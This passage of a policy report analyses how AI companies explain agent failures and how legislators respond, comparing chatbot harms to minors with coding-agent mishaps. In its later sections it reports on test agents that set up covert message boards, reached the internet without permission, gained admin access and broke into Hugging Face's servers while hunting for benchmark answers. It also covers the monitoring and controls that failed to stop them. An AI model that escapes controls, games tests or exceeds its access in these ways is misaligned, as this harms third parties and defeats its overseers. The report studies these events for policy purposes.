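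A company that blames user error may therefore do best when the audience hears little about anyone else. PocketOS's founder told the public about three vendors at once, which on this evidence should have helped him. But his case differs in an important way, because he had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, while the user in the experiment had made an innocent request.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied harms closer to the deletion cases. They recruited 199 American graduates as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm, one of which concerned lost business data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault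 again.

About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some of the fault in at least one story. What they did with it afterwards depends on the comparison one makes. Three jurors began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, and ended with three different ones:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
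| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion, so the victim and the user each took slightly more. The third blamed the company less than before. If the company should take on the AI's whole share, some blame was wrongly shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. The figure is 27% if proportional increases are considered fair.

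By either measure, blaming the machine can lead people to blame the customer. "The AI went rogue" seems to blame the product, but nobody can sue or fine an agent, and some people shift part of its share of the blame to the user. A company could benefit from this without claiming user error. In the data-loss story, one juror assigned half the fault to the victim because he had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

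The two sets of results are compatible. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone heavily. The mock jurors had to make their shares add up to 100%, as a court often must. Legislators don't have to divide blame this way, so they can think a customer was careless and a vendor negligent in the same case.

People might also choose an explanation to suit the remedy they already want, making it seem that the explanation had persuaded them. Nguyen and colleagues tested something similar by showing some jurors how their percentages would affect the victim's compensation under rules with a sharp cut-off. Ten of 258 verdicts crossed a cut-off, compared with three of 131 in the comparison group. Jurors seldom altered their findings to obtain a particular payment, though people with strong views on AI regulation might do so more often.

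### From blame to support for rules

No published experiment appears to have varied a company's explanation of an AI incident and then measured support for regulation. An explanation might affect that support in at least two ways.

Describing an AI agent's failure as a fixable bug could raise trust in the company. People who trust a company might want fewer rules, or they might be happier to let companies write them. To tell these apart, researchers could borrow the format of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that asked people to choose between pairs of proposed regulations and rate their support for each. The proposals differed in purpose (safety or innovation), in who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms), and in scope (national or international).

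Alternatively, an explanation could persuade people that the present rules are good enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled the relationships among Europeans' survey answers and found that support for legal requirements was strongly related to whether respondents thought existing EU regulation was adequate. A message such as "the system worked, and we caught the problem" might therefore do more to discourage a new law than an apology would. But the finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that changing people's opinion of the present rules would change their support for new ones.

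*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied what people read about safeguards, though in a very different setting. Respondents imagined working at a technology company in ten years' time and believing that its largest model had feelings or other experiences. Of the AI researchers who read nothing about safeguards, 54% supported the project, compared with 22% of those who read that the project had none. Each group had just under 180 people. Information about safeguards can therefore change even specialists' support, but this was support for a company's project, and nothing had yet gone wrong in the scenario.

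### An experiment that would test the claim

Most participants in these experiments were online workers, students or members of the public, who answered within minutes of reading a short text. The claim concerns legislators and diplomats, who have months to hear from advisers, lobbyists and constituents, and who may read about the next failure before they decide anything. Expertise might make them less likely to accept a weak explanation, but it would be unwise to assume this, because the people with technology backgrounds in Longoni and colleagues' sample generalised as readily as everyone else.

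Researchers could run a direct test by giving every participant the same news story, in which a coding agent deletes a company's live database, and varying only the vendor's statement.

| Vendor's statement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A neutral paragraph about the company's history | Baseline |
| "We have found the bug that caused this" | Effect of naming a cause |
| "We have found the bug that caused this and fixed it" | Effect of promising a repair |
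| "The customer had given the agent the wrong permissions" | Effect of blaming the user |

The baseline needs some statement from the company, because "the company declined to comment" might itself look like guilt. The experiment should also include a statement that attributes the failure to a bug but doesn't promise a fix. If support for rules fell equally with and without the promise, the diagnosis would be reassuring people and the promise would be adding nothing.

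Participants would then say how strongly they supported an official inquiry, compulsory reporting of such incidents, and compulsory testing before release. Six weeks later they would read about a failure at another company, with the same type of explanation, and answer again. This would show whether the explanations keep support for these measures from growing as failures repeat, which a single story can't show. Half the participants should read about a deletion that cost one firm some money, and half about one that disrupted a hospital, since a promise of a fix might limit support for these measures in the first case but not the second.

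The results would support the claim if people who read about the repair wanted fewer rules than the others did, and still did six weeks later. The results would weaken it if their views were no different, or if they wanted more rules. The last result is quite possible, because a company that announces a repair also admits that it sold a defective product. The attorneys general used OpenAI's explanation of sycophancy as such an admission.

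A small study that found no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. By the usual calculation, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. They could recruit that many members of the public, but probably not that many legislators. Legislative aides are a more realistic choice, and researchers could both ask their opinions and offer them a place at a real briefing on AI incidents, recording who accepts. With 150 aides, half of whom read about the bug alone and half about the bug and its repair, the study would reliably detect only an effect of nearly half a standard deviation or larger. Most of the differences in the brand experiments were smaller than that, so the study could easily miss a modest effect on the people who draft laws.

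## The legislative record: chatbot harms to minors compared with agent mishaps

No one has run that experiment on legislators, but recent history allows a rough comparison. Chatbot companies promised fixes after teenagers died, much as Replit and Railway did after customers lost data. A dozen states still passed laws on companion chatbots, while no legislature is known to have passed a law because an agent deleted a database.

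### Two deaths and the first chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had confided in a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. According to court documents cited by ABA Journal, he told it about his suicidal thoughts and it encouraged him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

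Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT never refused to continue the conversations despite his obvious distress, and that it talked him out of leaving a sign his family might have noticed.

New York passed the first law specifically about chatbots as part of its 2025 budget, before the Raines sued. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, companies that offer AI companions must tell users that they are talking to an AI at the start of a session and every three hours after that. They must also have a way to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to crisis services. These rules protect both adults and children.

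In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The seven included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI. The commission uses such orders to gather information, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

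### The promised fixes

When Garcia sued, Character.AI announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line. A year later it said it would stop minors from having open-ended chats and would check users' ages. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, and introduced them later that month. In December it added principles for users under 18 to the written rules for its models' behaviour.

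Parental controls and age checks restrict who can use a chatbot and how, much as limited permissions restrict an agent. Developers also promised to change the models themselves. In 2024, Character.AI announced changes to its models for under-18s to reduce sensitive or suggestive content, and OpenAI's new principles were meant to change how its models treat teenagers.

Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spoken with Sam Altman about the Raine case and said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions. He gave that interview on 23 September, and SB 243 became law less than three weeks later.

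The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Bonta doesn't sign bills and the legislature had already passed this one when he spoke. The earlier dates are better evidence. OpenAI announced its parental controls on 2 September, and legislators held their final votes about a week later instead of waiting to see whether the controls worked.

Newsom did veto a stricter bill on the same day, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children if it could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He said such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. A blocked bill is the kind of evidence needed to show that describing failures as fixable held off regulation, but Newsom didn't cite the companies' repairs. Connecticut passed a law with a similar test the following year.

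Companies had more success changing the text of SB 243. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, says that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives obtained changes such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar bills in six states. Most of them exempted web applications, which could exclude popular chatbots from Google and Meta, and all limited victims' ability to sue. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) describes companies trying to word state rules so that the rules don't cover some of their main products. Companies can do this without persuading anybody that the problem is fixed, and a company that expects a law to pass may gain more by helping to draft it than by announcing a repair.

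### State laws and federal bills in 2026

By August 2026, JCOTS had counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states that year, and governors had signed 16 of them. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* counts 464 bills in 49 states since 2025, more than JCOTS because it includes bills on AI in health care. It says lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt the bills.

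All twelve state laws compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content or giving parents controls over privacy and screen time. Several states thus legally required the sort of feature OpenAI had offered voluntarily.

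The table shows a selection of the laws and the main federal bills.

| Measure | Main duties | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Disclosure and crisis referrals for all users; penalties of up to $15,000 a day | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content; for known minors, no sexually explicit material, and reminders every three hours to take a break | In force since 1 January 2026 |
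| Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act | Reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages; measures against simulated emotional dependence in minors | Starts in 2027; the attorney general has proposed detailed rules |
| Connecticut's law | No companion chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions | Starts in 2027 |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | No AI companions for minors; age verification; criminal penalties if a chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct or solicits self-harm | Cleared committee 22–0 on 30 April 2026 |
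| KIDS Act (US House) | Disclosure, crisis resources and break reminders for minors who use chatbots | Passed the House on 29 June 2026 |
| Senate Commerce Committee package | "Family accounts" that let parents manage children's use of chatbots | Cleared committee on 5 August 2026 |

None of the federal bills has become law, and the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on the GUARD Act. Senators want companies to have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, which the House version leaves out (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that, in mid-November, supporters of a separate bill to make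 it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms were hoping to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

Congress has not passed a law on chatbots and children, despite unanimous committee votes. Since it couldn't pass a law with that much support, its failure to pass one on coding agents needs no special explanation.

### Suits under older laws

States could sue chatbot companies under existing law. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer-protection and privacy laws. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The complaint alleges that the company told parents the service was safe for minors while its age limits and filters were easy to get around. In one case, a child mentioned about 50 times that she intended to commit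 suicide, and no one alerted her parents. Kentucky wants penalties, the company's profits and a permanent order against the practices. It filed the suit about ten weeks after Character.AI promised to end open-ended chats for minors.

In its suit against OpenAI, Florida directly disputes the company's promise of a fix. The complaint that the Florida Attorney General (2026) filed on 1 June opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and its entire first numbered paragraph is "Not so." The state argues that the controls do little because a child's account need not be linked to a parent's. Even when the accounts are linked, parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and can never ask what information their child has given ChatGPT. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices and creating a public nuisance, and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

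On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that these suits mainly allege false claims of safety, with an emphasis on children. The suits also raise "rogue" agents, citing OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate count on agent testing. So attorneys general raised the issue of agents partly through cases they were bringing about children anyway.

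California was not among the nine states, and Bonta's favourable impression of OpenAI may be part of the reason. But his office also had less need to bring the same case, because the Raines and other families were already suing OpenAI in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that those families were still in court in December 2026.

### Why the promises worked out differently

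The most obvious difference between the chatbot and deletion cases is that identifiable young people died in the chatbot cases and nobody died in the deletion cases. Comparing chatbot incidents with each other also suggests that the deaths mattered. Microsoft promised to fix Bing in 2023 and OpenAI promised to fix GPT-4o's flattery in spring 2025, and neither episode led directly to a law. Similar promises did not prevent legislation once people had died. The comparison is imperfect because time had also passed and far more people were using chatbots. It is also hard to separate the effect of the victims' age from that of their deaths, but New York's law gives minors no extra protection, which suggests that legislators would have responded to suicides among adults too.

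Better evidence of causation can't explain why legislators treated chatbot harms differently from agent mishaps. An activity log can show which command deleted a database, but JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular chatbot features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommended legislation, because the worst harms were so severe and because companies had shown too little commitment to voluntarily proving their products safe. It also concluded from the history of social media that voluntary promises had been "largely ineffective".

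Bereaved parents were also unusually effective witnesses. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* reports that Garcia and Raine's parents testified to a Senate committee in 2025. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act about six weeks later with parents beside him, and parents watched the committee approve it. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that Hawley shared families' testimonials with the committee before the vote. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, he said the bill had survived a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Crane, whose car-rental customers had a weekend disrupted, had a much less moving story and didn't ask for a law. But testimony seems to help bills through committee more than it helps them to final passage. Parents have been telling Congress about social media for years, and the Senate's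 main bill on the subject has never become law.

The state suits came quickly because attorneys general could use existing law. They have long used consumer law against companies that mislead parents, and the firm representing Kentucky had helped lead the opioid and social media litigation. But consumer law isn't limited to children. Florida's deceptive-practices act counts businesses as consumers, so the state could have investigated whether a vendor had exaggerated the safety of a coding agent. Attorneys general probably brought no such cases more because they had other priorities than because they lacked the power.

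Protecting children also appeals to both parties. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) lists supporters as far apart as Mike Lee, a Utah conservative, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws, but it exempted child-safety protections, and JCOTS says that this led several states to concentrate on minors. *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (MultiState, 2026) says the administration also asked Congress to leave such state laws alone. Legislators who wanted to regulate coding agents had no similar exemption. The order is a good explanation for the focus on minors in 2026, but it came five months after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, and after New York and California had acted.

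Some critics think the response to chatbot harms to minors is the exception in this comparison. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that every new technology sets off a legislative reflex to "protect the children", and warns against moral panic. If she is right, legislatures would ordinarily have ignored both kinds of failure, and they reacted to chatbots more because children were involved than because of AI. The reflex would also be strong enough to override a company's reassurance, so the chatbot cases would be a poor guide to how officials respond to reassurance about anything else.

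Familiarity probably matters too. Surveys cited by JCOTS found that about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots. Far fewer people have given an agent access to a production database, so a legislator is much more likely to hear from a worried parent than from a Replit customer.

The remaining explanation is that businesses can settle their losses by contract. They usually can't recover much that way, as the vendors' terms show, but a legislator may still see a deleted database as a matter between two companies. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, would make developers liable for harm to businesses as well as consumers, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). There is no sign that it has cleared a committee, while Hawley's bill on children passed 22–0. However, a general liability law threatens AI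 companies far more than a rule about minors does, so they had more reason to fight the AI LEAD Act.

Mollenkamp reports that Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill in November 2026 to stop companies from using arbitration agreements to keep cases about online harm to minors out of court. They introduced it before a hearing on Roblox, a gaming platform where victims had run into such agreements. Cognition's agreement also sends disputes over its coding agent to private arbitration, but senators have shown no comparable interest in letting its customers sue in court.

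Deaths, and the political ease of protecting children, seem to explain most of the difference. The comparison is evidence against the strong claim that a promise to fix a product is enough to hold off regulation. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that such a promise sometimes works, because a promise that can't stop a bill backed by grieving parents might still satisfy an official who was only mildly concerned about a deleted database.

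### What governments did about agents before July 2026

Before July 2026, no legislature seems to have passed a binding statute because of an agent mishap. Steptoe's tracker covers only some federal bills, but its sections on consumer protection and on developers list many bills about chatbots and none specifically about agents. Governments did pay attention to agents, but mostly by issuing advice.

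| Measure | Binding? | Connection with a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | No | Gives deletion of a company's production code as an example of a risk |
| Chinese notices about OpenClaw, February and March 2026 | Mostly advice, but reportedly instructions for some state bodies | Warn that the agent may delete emails or production data |
| US standards work on agents, from January 2026 | No | Asked the public for examples and case studies |
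| California's SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Yes | None apparent; it covers advanced models generally |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Yes, from 2027 | None apparent; the legislature passed it before the Replit deletion |

Singapore's framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, and require human approval at important points. Its list of possible risks includes an example of deleted code that closely resembles the headlines about Replit, but nothing suggests that the Replit deletion prompted the framework.

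China went furthest in responding to the risks of agents. Its warnings concerned OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails. In February 2026 a security platform run by China's industry ministry warned that some OpenClaw installations were dangerous because of default or poor settings. In March the country's computer emergency response centre said that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and completely erase emails or important production data. The notice came a few weeks after the Meta director described her loss, but didn't mention her. According to press reports that month, government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had told staff not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

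These notices weaken the claim, because Chinese officials attributed much of the danger to bad settings, which is close to the user-error explanation, and still issued warnings and reportedly restricted the product. But their explanation may have influenced the kind of response they chose. If the problem is how people configure an agent, telling them to configure it better, or not to use it at work, looks reasonable and places no new duty on developers.

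The American work was voluntary. In January 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on securing agents, and in February it announced an initiative to develop standards for them. The January request covered attackers who hijack an agent and models that do damage without any attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. The center also asked for case studies, which suggests that officials were still collecting examples and hadn't yet decided that any of them called for a rule.

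The general laws on advanced AI were binding, but they didn't originate in agent mishaps. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 drew on their report, which cited laboratory evidence that models can deceive the people testing them. Developers often called such tests artificial, but this evidently didn't persuade the experts to ignore them. Padilla's colleague Scott Wiener added the bill's main transparency requirements on 9 July 2025, eleven days before Replit's chief executive apologised to Lemkin. Large developers must now publish their safety plans and report certain critical incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, which is far more serious than an agent deleting a customer's database.

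## A partial natural experiment: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

On 4 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing disabled one of the company's internal services by overloading it. Some had also gained administrator access to it. OpenAI revoked that access, patched the system and continued training the models, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. A week later, agents in OpenAI's tests were running their own code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

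The break-in looks like a partial natural experiment, in which events happen to change the thing a researcher wants to study. After earlier mishaps, developers had usually announced a repair or blamed a user, and officials had mostly stayed quiet. This time OpenAI came to call its failure a "warning shot", and officials demanded documents, opened inquiries and sued. The break-in also differed from the earlier mishaps in several other ways, any of which could explain the officials' response.

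### The repair that came first

OpenAI's chronology, published on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), begins on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it needed. It left the note in a shared service that stores software packages. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, but they used the service to exchange messages. On 26 May one of them used it to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. A team at the company saw some of this in late May. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote in a letter to Sam Altman that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the tests continued (Casar, 2026).

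The security team responded more seriously to the outage on 4 July. It opened an incident the next day, blocked a known route to administrator powers, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed testing the models' hacking skills. On 8 July, the day OpenAI says the rebuild was finished, agents found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

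These repairs were sensible, but they closed only particular routes and left the models as inclined as before to look for others. The people leading the response knew about an outage, a flaw and some loose credentials, and they dealt with all three. OpenAI writes that they didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it weeks earlier.

A routine fix preceded a larger failure of the same kind, at the same company, within days. This illustrates how treating a failure as a separate, closed defect can stop people from noticing a pattern. In this case, it was OpenAI's staff who missed the pattern. Officials couldn't have reacted to the outage, whatever OpenAI called it, because it wasn't public at the time. OpenAI could have reacted, but it restarted the tests that led to the attack. Keeping them switched off would have prevented this attack, though perhaps not a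 similar one from some other test.

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability, and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to METR, the independent evaluator, 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and over 700 of the agents joined the attack (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Four days later, OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion.

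A different fix might have worked. OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards that protect its public products. It later found that a model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight. Still, both results suggest that the July repair failed because OpenAI chose the wrong controls, rather than because controls are useless against such agents.

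### From "security incident" to "warning shot"

OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The title of its post described a "security incident during model evaluation" that OpenAI and Hugging Face had partnered to address, which is a friendly way to describe an attacker and its victim. OpenAI (2026) listed five actions:

- stricter controls on its infrastructure while it patched the flaws;
- a forensic investigation with Hugging Face;
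- a report to the maker of the package software about a flaw the agents had exploited;
- access for Hugging Face to models that could help it defend itself;
- stronger protections for future training and tests.

Much of this resembles the bug framing in earlier cases, with a flaw to patch and a list of improvements. OpenAI also described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which makes it sound as if they were merely too diligent. But the same post called the break-in "unprecedented" and conceded that the models' alignment needed work, so OpenAI never publicly explained the incident as purely a bug. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it marked "an important moment for AI safety".

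On 28 July OpenAI wrote that the unreleased model in the attack was a research prototype, which it had since deactivated and encrypted, and that it had found nothing else as severe. It also disclosed that agents had got into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. Although OpenAI had called the incident an important moment for safety, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington that week to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

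On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be its first with "critical" hacking abilities under its own safety rules. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards, and that Altman expected a safe release to take longer. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting those safety rules, known as the Preparedness Framework. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI denied these measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. Astra's abilities were also a reason for them, so even OpenAI's own change of course can't be attributed to the break-in alone. OpenAI has since released Astra.

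In its 26 August post, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company "and for the world". It also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it had focused on software flaws and the models' fixation with the test. In August it wrote that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Patching the package service would not fix any of these problems, so OpenAI promised to train models to stop safely when they can't complete a task, to monitor the reasoning of powerful models during tests, and to decide who can halt a run.

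Journalists used the phrase "warning shot" five weeks before OpenAI did. Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* the day after OpenAI's first post, and asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation. In this case, at least, the press didn't wait for the developer to say how serious the failure was.

"Warning shot" is more alarming than "security incident", but it isn't necessarily more damaging to the company. OpenAI applied it to what highly capable agents can now do and added that other developers' models would soon be comparable, which attributes the danger to the technology as a whole. Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep objected to stories about rogue AI for this reason. He told Muncaster that the AI didn't "lower the guardrails" or decide to keep going after the first warnings, and that people at OpenAI did.

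### Letters, briefings and inquiries

Officials began to react within two days of OpenAI's first post.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's public position | Official reaction in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | "Unprecedented" security incident, with a list of repairs | |
| 23 July | | White House says it is monitoring; two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 31 July | | House subcommittee leaders request a briefing |
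| 3 August | | State attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 10 August | | Casar and other House members send questions |
| 18 August | Safety rules under revision, some training on hold | |
| 26 August | "Warning shot" | |
| 2 September | | Casar rejects OpenAI's answers as insufficient |
| About 8 September | | Senator Hawley opens an investigation |
| Mid-September | | California announces an investigation |
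| 16 November | A challenge that every major lab has identified | California sues |

The White House had the mildest reaction. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported only that the White House was following the incident.

Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested the briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in time. They cited OpenAI's 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, alongside a Reuters report that the company hadn't noticed for a week. They were right not to treat OpenAI's first account as complete, because by the company's own later chronology,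 the alert that led it to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

Fifteen states joined a demand for transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A blog post, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, dates the letter from the attorneys general to 3 August and quotes its reference to "red flags" inside OpenAI before the intrusion. The attorneys general learned of these from press reports, since OpenAI hadn't yet published its chronology. The Pennsylvania announcement also wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, which was an internal prototype. Officials had imperfect information, though this mistake made the company look worse.

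Casar's group, which Doris Matsui of California helped to lead, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly pointing to a conference talk and the reports it had already published. Casar responded on 2 September with a list of what was still missing, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had told any law-enforcement agency. He also criticised the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Casar separately asked the Speaker of the House to hold hearings with AI executives, and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to three of them asking for a pause in development.

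Josh Hawley, the Republican senator behind the GUARD Act on chatbots and children, went further and opened a formal investigation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and gave them until 1 October to hand over internal communications and technical records. He also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". OpenAI replied that this was an important moment for AI safety, nearly the same phrase it had given Fortune in July, and mentioned its detailed report. Hawley had already read the report and accused the company of withholding important details from it.

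Most of the early reactions came before OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot", so the phrase can't have caused them. But the August report gave officials more information to use. Casar's September letter relies on it, and on METR's report, for the number of agents and the first breach in May. A vaguer report might have done OpenAI less harm, although Casar and Hawley also complained about what the actual one left out.

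### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in 2025 that he was encouraged by OpenAI's response to a teenager's death. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company over its agents, two months after his office said it was investigating the break-in (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He filed the 31-page suit in San Francisco Superior Court, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

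Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that its testing was secure. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and complains that OpenAI's statements, along with press reports, "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI.

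Bonta wanted to make the event sound less extraordinary, because a company is easier to hold responsible for ordinary carelessness than for something nobody could have foreseen. His approach runs against the claim about forestalled regulation, which assumes that "bug" calms officials and that more dramatic language would move them to act. California's AB 316 still lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and OpenAI's word "unprecedented" fits that argument. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the word for this reason, but candour about a new danger can serve a company's interests, just as a modest bug report can.

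California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to 北京日报's *失控80多次只公开披露27起，OpenAI被加州总检察长告了！* (2026), a Beijing Daily page that carries a Global Times report, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The same report lists other organisations whose systems the agents allegedly accessed or attacked, including the Wikimedia Foundation, the software library RubyGems and Australian government websites. In some cases the agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and home addresses.

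If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the incidents were not public. OpenAI didn't need to explain those to hold officials off, because officials didn't know about them. That problem is different from bug framing and possibly worse. But "lost control" could cover anything from a serious attack to an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page, and the total doesn't show how many incidents were serious. California says it can't judge this either, because OpenAI refused to give it details. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

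OpenAI voluntarily disclosed further incidents, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes one set. "Unexpected or concerning" is much milder than "warning shot", though the incidents may have been milder too. OpenAI could use strong language about its best-known failure and milder language about the others, so its wording in the Hugging Face case doesn't show that it had stopped giving reassuring explanations in general.

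OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. It also said that it had published its findings, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint has some merit. After the break-in, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had also broken into outside companies' systems, and Meta then found the same of its models.

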